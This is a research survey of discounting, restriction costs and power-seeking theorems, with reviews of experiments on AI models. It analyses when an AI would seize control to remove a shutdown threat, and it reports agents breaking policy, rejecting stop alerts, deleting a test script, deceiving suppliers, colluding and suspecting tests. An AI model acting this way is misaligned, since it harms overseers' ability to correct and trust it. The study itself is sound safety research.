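The error is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the trader's beliefs, and it is zero when the beliefs are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning its consumption shrinks towards zero.

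A patient trader can therefore survive some mistakes. Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin. A trader with γ = 0.995 who believes heads comes up 45% of the time has an index of −0.01004, just above the −0.01005 of a trader with γ = 0.99 and correct beliefs. If the patient trader instead believes the chance of heads is 40%, their index drops to −0.025 and they vanish.

How fast this happens is easiest to see for traders with logarithmic value, who spend a fraction 1 − γ of their wealth at each step and invest the rest. If two of them have the same beliefs but discount factors of 0.995 and 0.99, the more patient trader's wealth grows about 0.5% faster per step. This gap, the same as in the earlier example, reduces the less patient trader's share of their combined wealth from half to under 1% in 1,000 steps. A rule that made the patient trader set aside another 0.5% of its wealth at each step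 would remove its advantage.

The theorem assumes that total resources have an upper limit, and Blume and Easley note that it can fail if resources grow too quickly. It also assumes complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome. Under these assumptions, a trader's attitude to risk does not affect whether the trader survives. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), also by Blume and Easley, shows that attitude to risk can matter in incomplete markets, and that the market may then fail to favour accurate beliefs. Real markets are incomplete, so patience and good judgement probably help a trader survive but do not guarantee it.

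### Copying a rival's strategy

An agent without special restrictions might keep its share by doing whatever its most successful rival does. This idea is called strategy stealing, after an argument about games in which an extra move is never a disadvantage. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any move and then use that strategy itself, so the second player can't have one.

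In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to competition between people and AI systems with different goals. The assumption is that whatever an AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources and well-aligned AI could do too. The people would then end up with a similar amount of influence and could decide later how to use it.

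When a restriction binds only one side, the restricted agent can see what its rival is doing but can't copy it. A rule that takes a fixed amount once slightly reduces the agent's share, while one that slows growth keeps reducing it for as long as the rule lasts. A limit can therefore harm each agent far less when everyone accepts it than when it binds only one.

Differences in patience are a harder case. Christiano expects actors who care less about the long term to have less influence over it, but he regards this as a one-time disadvantage. The Ramsey and Blume–Easley models seem to imply that the disadvantage keeps growing. Both can be right, because they describe different kinds of impatience. If someone spends 90% of their wealth now and invests the rest for good, while an equally rich rival invests everything, they start with about 9% of the total invested and keep that share. But if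 they keep spending a little more than the rival at every step, their share shrinks towards zero.

A critic in the discussion of the post raised human error as another exception. If an AI defers to its users' short-term wishes, it may follow them into bad decisions that a rival planning for the long term would avoid. Christiano replied that these wishes include gaining influence and staying in control of it, as the users would understand both on reflection, so the AI would still accumulate resources for them. That answer depends on the AI being good at working out what its users would want on reflection. Some people may also hand their resources to an AI that doesn't share their goals, which leaves no strategy to copy.

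### When share matters to a goal

This affects an agent only if it would be worse off with a rival's resources doubled and its own unchanged. Suppose a restricted agent and its rival start with equal resources, and the agent grows by 1% per step while the rival grows by 1.5%. After 1,000 steps, the restricted agent has almost 21,000 times what it started with, but only 0.7% of their combined resources. If it wants to make paperclips and steel is plentiful, its rival's wealth doesn't harm it. If both are bidding for the same hundred plots of land, it can probably afford only one.

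Share matters in the same way for market leadership, voting power and the ability to win a fight. It can matter even to an agent with a modest goal if a much stronger rival could take what the agent needs. For example, a shop that wants to serve 500 regular customers can ignore a competitor's growth unless the competitor becomes rich enough to buy the shop's building.

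## What theorems about power-seeking do and do not add

Several researchers have proved versions of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Nick Bostrom stated in 2012, building on work by Stephen Omohundro. The thesis is that a few things, such as survival and resources, help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The theorems are mostly about how many goals would make an agent prefer more power to less, not how much the agent would lose without it. The size of that loss matters for the common claim, usually based on this thesis, that a patient agent will find almost any limit on its resources intolerable, whatever its goals are.

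### Why most goals favour open options

The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a fixed reward, and the full list of rewards represents the agent's goal. The power of a state is how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible goals, if it always acted optimally:

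power = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (best achievable value − reward in the current state).

The formula leaves out the current reward because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, the right door leads to a hall with two rooms, and the agent stays forever in whichever room it picks. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the left room has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random draws.

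There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three rooms, and in four of them the best room is on the right. The general proof uses a similar count. If the futures available on the right include a copy of those on the left, then swapping rewards between the left side and its copy pairs each goal that favours going left with one that favours going right. At least as many ways of shuffling the rewards therefore favour going right as favour going left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" goals favour an action.

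An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 cares only about the next state, so it is as likely to go left as right. As γ approaches 1, the places where the agent can end up matter more. The results that hold for every discount factor require one action's futures to contain a full copy of the other's, and few environments meet this condition. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, the case γ = 1, comparing the places where the agent can settle is enough. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, and it could settle in several other places, avoiding shutdown is best for most goals. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is better for most goals, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. Turner and colleagues left to future work the question of how far this result about behaviour extends to discount factors just below 1.

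More patience can also change which option has more power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) studies how incentives carry over from one discount rate to another. A small example shows that they don't always carry over. In position A, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second room, but it must come straight back. In position B, it must spend one step in a corridor and can then settle in either of two rooms. With random rewards as before, A's power falls from 0.67 to 0.58 as γ goes from 0 to 1, while B's rises from 0.5 to 0.67. B has more power only if γ is above about 0.62.

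The more powerful option also doesn't always suit most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first route is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

### What the agent loses in this model

Suppose a rule locks the right-hand door at the fork. Without the rule, the agent picks the best of three rooms, which is worth 3/4 per step on average. With the rule, it gets 1/2. Ignoring the few steps it takes to reach a room, the average loss is about 25 at γ = 0.99 and 250 at γ = 0.999, which in both cases is a third of what the agent would get without the rule. This is an additive loss, like the one from rule A. For a third of goals, the best room is on the left, so agents with those goals lose nothing.

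The same pattern holds for the model in general because it has finitely many states. As in the finite models discussed earlier, a patient enough agent's loss grows no faster than its effective horizon. Some states could stand for greater wealth than others, but nothing in the model makes resources grow. The definition of power also divides out the horizon, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent stands to lose 25 units or 250. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it.

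### A model with resources in it

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly. Their universe consists of separate regions, and an agent needs resources to take certain actions in them. An action can use up resources, return them or produce more. The agent has a fixed number of steps and cares only about the final state of each region, so there is no discounting and we can't use the model to study the effect of patience.

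The main theorem is about a region the agent is indifferent to. Suppose some plan for that region returns all the resources it uses and yields extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

The paper illustrates this with a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with 1,000 zeros and is indifferent to a second region, also with 1,000 bits, where people live. If the agent may use both, it destroys the second region and turns all 1,000 zeros into 1s. If a rule protects the second region, the agent has to destroy half of its own zeros to convert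 the other half, so it ends up with 500 ones, a relative cost of 50%.

If the agent's own region has a million zeros instead, the agent still loses 500 because of the rule, but it would otherwise have had 500,500, so it loses only 0.1%. An agent that can take the bits freely will take them in both cases, but in the second case, a 1% risk that the attempt would leave it with nothing is enough to deter it.

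Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful energy in space would not by itself protect people on Earth. An agent indifferent to people would still strip the Earth unless it would lose more than it gained by doing so. This is correct in their model, but abundance elsewhere makes deterrence easier, because the agent gives up a smaller share of the available resources by leaving the Earth alone.

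Each bit in the example yields one unit of energy, once, so nothing compounds. In the general model, resources can produce more resources, so a rule that delayed the first solar panels could greatly reduce what the agent gains. Whether it would depends on the growth rates someone puts into the model, but the theorem holds in both cases.

### When every agent wants more

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, drops most of these assumptions about the environment. An agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Its power is the range of probabilities it can give to those outcomes. Tarsney then considers an agent about whose goals nobody knows anything, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and proves four results about its choice between two positions:

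- If the first position offers everything the second does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first.
- If the first extends the second's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Extra money, energy or computing power might do this if it helped with every possible goal.
- If the first only contains a copy of the second's possibilities, with the outcomes relabelled, the agent is at least as likely to choose it.
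- If the first extends such a copy in every direction, the agent is more likely to choose it, but not certain to.

The first result roughly applies to survival, since an agent that survives can usually still do nothing. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so these comparisons often don't apply.

A fifth result shows that no measure of power can settle every comparison between positions. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes gets what it wants with certainty in the first position and 92% of the time in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets it 11% of the time in the first position and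 25% in the second. Which position is better therefore depends on how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

Tarsney thinks the results are most informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find such power attractive, unless it already had very good prospects or would lose a lot by trying to get it. In a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky, the results may predict little.

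If a position extends an agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will accept some risk to reach it, but that risk could be 50% or one in a billion. Tarsney makes almost no claims about quantities, because such claims need assumptions about the agent's likely goals. Tarsney's paper also does not show that gaining power means taking it from others, or that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

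### What it is worth to remove a shutdown threat

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) quantifies the incentive to seize control. In its model, an AI system earns a reward of 1 at each step, with a chance p each time that people shut it down for good. If it instead seizes control at the start, it gives up the first step's reward and takes a one-time penalty of C, but nobody can shut it down afterwards.

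If the system cooperates, the survival-adjusted discount factor from the first section applies, and its future is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it seizes control, its future is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, these come to 50.25 and 99 − C. Seizing control therefore gains the system 48.75 − C steps of reward, so it cooperates if C is above 48.75. With the same p, it cooperates whenever γ is below about 0.91, even if C is zero and seizing control loses it only one step of reward.

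In this model of conflict between people and AI, the gain from removing the threat is additive, because the system's reward per step never grows and removing the threat only adds more steps at the same reward. At γ = 0.999 the gain is worth 908 steps, so it rises roughly with the horizon. Unlike the share of value lost under rule A, the share lost to the threat rises with patience, from about half at γ = 0.99 to 91% at γ = 0.999, because the threat keeps the effective horizon below 100 steps however patient the system is. A very patient agent therefore has a strong reason to remove a recurring threat of shutdown, even if nothing compounds.

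Saklakov's assumption that the attempt always succeeds matters a great deal. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which the system would try if a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown and C were zero. It also adds growth in the system's reward, which the original model doesn't have. The risk of shutdown is 1% per step throughout.

| Discount factor | Growth in reward per step | Value of removing the threat for certain | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
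|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | none | 49 | 51% |
| 0.999 | none | 908 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 130 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 9,900 | 1% |

With no growth, the system at γ = 0.99 would try only if its odds of success were slightly better than even. If its reward grows by 1% per step, it would try even with a 99% chance of failure.

The incentive gets stronger as the operators become more suspicious. With γ = 0.99 and no growth, if they raise the risk of shutdown from 1% to 5% per step, the value of removing the threat rises from 49 steps to 82. Saklakov argues that this can push both sides towards conflict, because people who expect the system to fight will try to shut it down first.

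The paper also says, citing Turner and colleagues, that almost all reward functions give an agent a reason to remove the threat. Their theorem is weaker, since "most" can mean a bare majority of shuffles. Saklakov's own figures include cases where the agent does better by cooperating, such as γ = 0.99 with a cost of 50.

### Do the theorems apply to real systems?

The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written the most detailed criticism of these theorems, points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that something can help with an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents wanting power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and none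 of the theorems shows this.

That seems right, and Tarsney says his paper doesn't defend the whole argument. The best reply is that a scruple is only as strong as the weight the agent gives it. If breaking a rule bothers an agent as much as losing 500 units of reward, the scruple works like any other fixed penalty, and a sufficiently patient agent will accept the penalty and break the rule. A scruple that grows with what is at stake, or that rules the act out completely, doesn't have this weakness.

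Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises another objection to the shuffled goals, noting that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever it would do if someone rearranged them. A person can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values over these four acts favour a crime, but this is no reason to expect the person to commit one. The shuffled values matter only if training could easily have produced them, and the theorems don't model training.

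Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They say that some goals are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify good ones, but that it may be hard to find goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking. Turner later extended the results to many kinds of imperfect decision-making, and showed that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. This answers the complaint that real systems are not optimal, but it doesn't show that training picks goals anything close to randomly.

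Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is the best choice for most goals. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down. In the second case, counting states is not a good guide to what agents want.

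This objection is strong against arguments that rely on relabelled states, but weaker against Tarsney's first result, which doesn't involve relabelling. If an agent outside Dreamland can count sheep whenever it likes, staying outside gives it everything Dreamland offers and more, however many states Dreamland has.

Thorstad argues against Benson-Tilsen and Soares that designers could simply make the agent care strongly about the region where people live, or give it values with an upper limit. But in the bit universe, an agent that cares about a region still rearranges it to suit its own values, which may not be what the people there want. And an upper limit greatly reduces the agent's loss from a restriction only if the agent can get close to that limit while obeying the restriction. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves recommend choosing goals carefully or building agents that don't maximise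 at all, so the disagreement is largely about how hard this is.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because language models understand morality well. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. Turner responds to this kind of argument that a system may know exactly what people want and still not be motivated to do it. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence either way. Experiments in which models face such choices are more informative, and the next section covers them.

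### Where growth and the shape of value come in

The theorems support the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, at least when nobody knows which goal an agent has. They don't support the claim that limits on resources are intolerable to patient agents in general. Whether a limit is intolerable depends on how long the resources can keep growing, how much the agent values the extra units, and whether the limit does more than delay the agent. None of the theorems settles these questions for a real system.

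A recurring threat of shutdown, by contrast, can take away most of a patient agent's future even if the agent's resources never grow. To conclude that the agent would resist, we must still assume that it values continued operation and has a reasonable chance of success.

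## What is known about the patience and behaviour of current AI systems

To use the formulas to calculate how much a real AI system loses under a restriction, we need to know how patient it is and how much it values extra resources. That loss predicts the system's behaviour only if the system breaks rules more often when it stands to gain more. Researchers have measured all three properties, but mostly in different models and settings.

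### Patience

Psychologists measure patience by asking people to choose between money now and more money later, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices to Claude, Gemini and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The usual scoring assumes the 1/(1 + kt) curve from the first section, with t in days. A higher k means less patience, and a reward loses half its value after 1/k days.

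| Respondent | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |

By this measure, the models are five to eight times as patient as the human controls. Three models have identical scores, probably only because the 27 questions can't distinguish between them.

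A second test of the Qwen models gave a very different answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate amount, that would make each model switch from taking the money now to waiting. The median k for Qwen3-4B was 0.018, which makes it less patient than people. For Qwen3-8B, they found no switching point on 19 of the 27 questions. Some answers made little sense. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week and mentioned inflation. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once.

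The two tests differ enough to change whether a restriction causes a finite or an infinite loss. A constant discount factor with the same half-value point gives Qwen3-4B an effective horizon of about 580 days on the first test and about 80 days on the second. For an agent with linear value, the loss from rule B becomes infinite at a horizon of 201 steps, which lies between these two figures if each step is one day. The conversion is rough because the two discount curves separate at long delays. With k = 0.0016, a reward ten years away keeps 15% of its value, compared with 2% under the matching constant discount factor.

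Some answers fit no discount factor. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, had Qwen3-4B choose between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later, and varied both the delay and the premium for waiting. The curve they fitted to its choices implies that the premium needed for the model to choose the later payment shrinks as the delay grows, whereas it would grow for an agent with any discount factor below 1. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the premium did grow with the delay, although the model hardly discounted short delays.

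Patience can also depend on the role a model plays. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve older models on small payments due in one week or four weeks. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave scattered answers. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, became patient when told to be future-oriented and impatient when told to be present-oriented. They also became more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient when playing someone in a national disaster. For models like these, a single figure for patience means little without the prompt that produced it.

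The best models can at least apply a time limit they are given. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a deadline and asked them to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. One version of Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. The Claude models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a few others chose correctly in at least 95% of cases.

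### Why a questionnaire may not reveal a planning horizon

A model that answers these questions receives no money and has nothing to spend it on. Its training text includes a lot of advice about saving and self-control, so its answers may reflect that advice more than how it would act.

Choices between money now and money later would not reveal an agent's patience if it could invest, even if the money were real. At a return of 1% a day, $31 today grows to $33.24 in a week, so the agent should take $31 now over $33 in a week, however patient it is.

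An agent working on a task also usually has a goal with its own time span. In the vending machine simulation, only the balance after a year counts, so a dollar earned on day 5 is worth as much as one earned on day 360, and more if the model can reinvest it. A model that pursues this score will act patiently during the year but have no reason to care about what happens afterwards, however it answers a questionnaire about patience.

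Poor planning can also look like impatience. In the original *Vending-Bench*, every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. An observer might mistake such errors for a sign that the model gives little weight to next month's sales.

A more direct test would give the agent a task in which it can give up some reward now for a benefit that arrives 10, 100 or 1,000 steps later. The longest delay at which it still makes that trade would show how far ahead it plans in that setting. The earlier experiment, which offered 4 points now or 1,000 points after six steps, was a simple version of this test, but it used a planning program whose discount factor the researchers had chosen.

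### How models value extra resources

The best evidence on this comes from gambles. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble that was equally likely to pay 50% or 150% of its average value. They raised the average from $10 to $10 million and looked for the sure sum at which each model stopped gambling. A model that accepts $90 instead of a gamble worth $100 on average gives up 10% to avoid the risk.

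The table shows this percentage for four frontier models. It also lists the value of σ, the measure of diminishing returns from earlier, that each percentage implies if the payout is all the agent has.

| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | Approximate σ at $10 | Approximate σ at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
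| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.75 | 1.9 |

At $10, all four models are below σ = 1, the range in which a limit on growth can cause an infinite loss for a sufficiently patient agent. At $10 million, three of them are above 1. A test with small sums would therefore overstate how sensitive these models are to limits on growth when large sums are involved. Two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of neutral at every level.

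These values of σ may be too high, though. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that their method doesn't distinguish disliking risk from valuing each extra dollar less. A model that avoids risk but values every dollar equally would also turn down the gamble. Its loss from slower growth would be closer to that of an agent with linear value.

The answers may also come from arithmetic rather than a lasting preference. On small gambles, newer GPT models are much closer to risk-neutral than older ones, and Mikaelson and colleagues suspect this is because they calculate the average payouts and choose the higher one. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B values gains almost linearly when it reasons first. Yet a prompt telling it to feel afraid made it refuse nearly every gamble.

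Kimi K3 took less risk when choosing for a person than when choosing for itself. Given a choice between a sure amount and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, it switched to the sure amount at about 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a person. An AI agent that runs a business for someone may therefore be more cautious with the profits than a test of its "own" preferences would suggest.

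Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found more stability in how models rank against one another. They tested six models on flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. Five of the six kept almost the same rank from most cautious to boldest across the tasks. Grok 4 was the exception, as it was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Both results can hold, since every model could become more cautious as the stakes rise while their order stays the same.

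Money may be the wrong resource to ask about if the restriction limits something else, such as autonomy. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, an AI system chose between making a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10, which averages 45. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble's average was higher. Claude Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 and wrote that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If that is true, limiting its autonomy matters to it only if that stops it from achieving something else. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about gambles may not predict what agents do.

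### When agents break rules

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied what agents do when a shortcut would help them finish a task. In one of its seven tasks, a cloud service is about to run short of funds. The agent may scale the service down or ask for an extension, but company policy forbids taking credits from another team without approval. The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of every task, 1,680 runs in total.

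Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The versions differed as follows:

| Change to the task | Change in how often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The permitted route no longer works | +15.7 percentage points |
| The policy allows the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The policy is vague | +4.8 |
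| Success is critical | 0.0 |
| The shortcut is allowed but no longer useful (compared with allowed and useful) | −7.6 |

The first result is that agents broke the rule against the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs when the permitted route was blocked, compared with 4 of 210 when it worked. The definition of cost would lead us to expect this, because the rule costs an agent very little if it can finish the task by the permitted route, but the whole task if it can't. In most of the cases of rule-breaking that a review of the transcripts supported, the agent had tried the permitted route first.

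Raising the stakes had no effect, but this is weak evidence against the theory because the permitted route was open in those runs. Agents finished 98.9% of the tasks in which it was open. If an agent can succeed while obeying a rule, making success more important adds little to what the agent loses by obeying. A fairer test would raise the stakes with the permitted route blocked, a combination the benchmark doesn't include.

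Other results are harder to explain only by how much an agent loses by following the rule. Even when the permitted route was blocked, agents broke the rule in fewer than one run in five. When both were 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4. The reminder didn't change what the agent stood to gain, so it must have worked in some other way.

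Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for agents that go beyond what a task requires by gathering resources, evading oversight or resisting termination. Seven models worked as system administrators on a Linux computer, doing ten tasks in a row. After correcting for errors by the AI judge, the researchers found such behaviour in 0% to 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but the researchers think that some of its cases were confusion about the task and not attempts to gain power.

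In half the runs, the prompt included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. This warning alone did not increase power-seeking. Before correction, the rate was 1% with the warning and 2% without it, a difference of about seven cases. Earlier calculations implied that a patient agent would gain a lot by removing a threat of shutdown, but here the agent could avoid termination by passing more tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair tasks it had failed.

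Models were less cooperative when told to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the security alerts that told it to abandon its work, and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40%. Both doubted that the alerts were genuine, with some reason, because the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages. It is therefore unclear whether the models were protecting their work or guarding against fraud.

Persistence also seems to matter. After 15 turns of failing to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested its work. Grok 4 Fast, which usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns, almost never cheated. Across all models, power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as in those that took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues treat the number of turns as a measure of difficulty, so this result doesn't show that longer horizons lead to more power-seeking. They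 leave runs of days or weeks, in which an agent's control could compound, to future work.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of invented scenarios and found that giving an agent an explicit long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor. However, it included only scenarios in which at least one model had already misbehaved.

### Agents that can reinvest their takings

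*Vending-Bench* is closer to the situation in the formulas, because a model can spend what it earns on more stock. The 2025 paper presents it partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital. In the September 2026 runs by Andon Labs, GPT-6 Sol turned $500 into an average of $14,428 over a simulated year, second only to GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.7 reached $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235.

All three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. They did not collude when they ran competing machines. An earlier group of models did, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

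These agents break ordinary rules of business when they can profit from it, but the results don't show whether compounding affects this, because every run starts with the same sum and lasts a year. The transcripts could partly test it. If models respond to compounding, they should take a larger share of their chances to cheat in the first few weeks, when extra money still has time to compound, than later. The timing should make little difference if they cheat out of habit.

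Newer models may also recognise the simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a post by Andon Labs, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the benchmark's paper. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest models available, so its low rank probably reflects its suspicions more than its ability to run a business.

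### An experiment that would separate the two kinds of gain

None of these studies varies both how long an agent has to plan for and whether it can reinvest its gains. A fairly simple experiment could vary both. Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop that earns 1% a day on its working capital, and is scored on the money it has at the end. A rule requires it to pay $1 a day in refunds. Any refunds it withholds go into a locked account that counts towards the score but earns nothing in one version, and into working capital in the other. Each run lasts 10, 100 or 365 days.

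Breaking the rule brings in $1 on the first day in all six cases. The agent chooses its refund policy once, at the start, so a longer run doesn't give it more chances to cheat. The instructions also state a penalty for breaking the rule. This penalty is subtracted from the final score, and the experimenter varies it from run to run. The table shows the largest penalty that different kinds of agent would accept in runs of 10, 100 and 365 days.

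| Kind of agent | Locked account | Working capital |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises its final score | $10, $100, $365 | $10, $170, $3,678 |
| Maximises its score but overlooks reinvestment | $10, $100, $365 | $10, $100, $365 |
| Looks only ten days ahead | $10, $10, $10 | $10, $10, $10 |
| Never breaks the rule | None | None |

The most informative case is a run of 365 days with a penalty of $1,000. An agent that maximises its score would break the rule only if it could reinvest the money. The other three would obey in both versions. An agent that breaks the rule equally often in all six cases is probably responding to something other than the gain, such as the wording of the rule.

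This design cannot test for diminishing returns, because the gain and the penalty are both certain and both in dollars. An agent that prefers more money to less will make the same choice whether it values money linearly or logarithmically. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could replace the penalty with a risk. Suppose breaking the rule doubles the final score but carries a risk of losing 90% of the doubled score. An agent with linear value would break the rule if the risk were below 56%, while one with logarithmic value would do so only if it were below 30%.

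The experiment need not be expensive, because the agent makes its choice on the first day and the experimenter can end each run soon afterwards. The number of runs needed depends on how often models break the rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 18%, about the size of the effect of blocking the permitted route in *Instrumental Choices*, the experimenter would need around 55 runs in each case. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% would take nearly 600 runs in each case.

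## Choosing restrictions and goals that keep the loss tolerable

A developer who has to restrict a patient agent can reduce the agent's loss by changing the restriction or by compensating the agent for accepting it. Advice on both follows mostly from the arithmetic in earlier sections. The developer can also train the agent to want things that take fewer resources to satisfy, or to look less far ahead. Researchers have published proposals for both kinds of training and tried parts of them on language models.

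### Milder versions of the same rule

Suppose a developer wants the shop to hand over part of its profit. The shop earns $10,000 in its first year, so a levy of half the profit and a flat levy of $5,000 a year start out the same. After fifty years, the shop has $1.1 million under the proportional levy, $5.9 million under the flat one, and $11.7 million with no levy. The flat levy never leaves the shop with less than half of what it would otherwise have, because it is equivalent to a single charge of $50,000 at the start. But it raises only $250,000 in total, compared with about $1 million from the proportional levy, so it is a good substitute only if the developer needs a fixed sum.

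A rule that isn't about growth can still slow it. Suppose the shop sells its stock every ten days, makes 5% each time and reinvests everything. If each order has to wait a day for human approval, the shop completes ten rounds in the time it would otherwise complete eleven. After one year it has 15% less than it would have had without the wait, and after three years it has 38% less. An overseer can avoid this loss by checking orders while the goods are in transit, or by auditing some of them afterwards, but a late check can't stop a harmful order from going out.

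When a limit on growth is necessary, making it temporary greatly reduces the loss. If the shop has to give up half its profit for only the first five years, it ends that period with 79% of the capital it would have had, and it stays about two and a half years behind. If the developer holds the money and returns it at the end of that period, the shop is only 4% short, or less than five months behind.

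The same is true of rule B, which banned growth of 0.5% per step. A ban of 100 steps costs an agent with linear value at most 39% of its prospects, however patient it is, while a permanent ban can cost nearly everything. (If growth has a ceiling and the agent has no rivals, a very patient agent loses almost nothing.)

The agent has to believe that the limit will end, though. At γ = 0.995, a one-in-four chance that the ban is permanent raises the relative loss from 39% to 54%. And if the limit ends when the agent passes a safety test, the agent has a strong reason to cheat.

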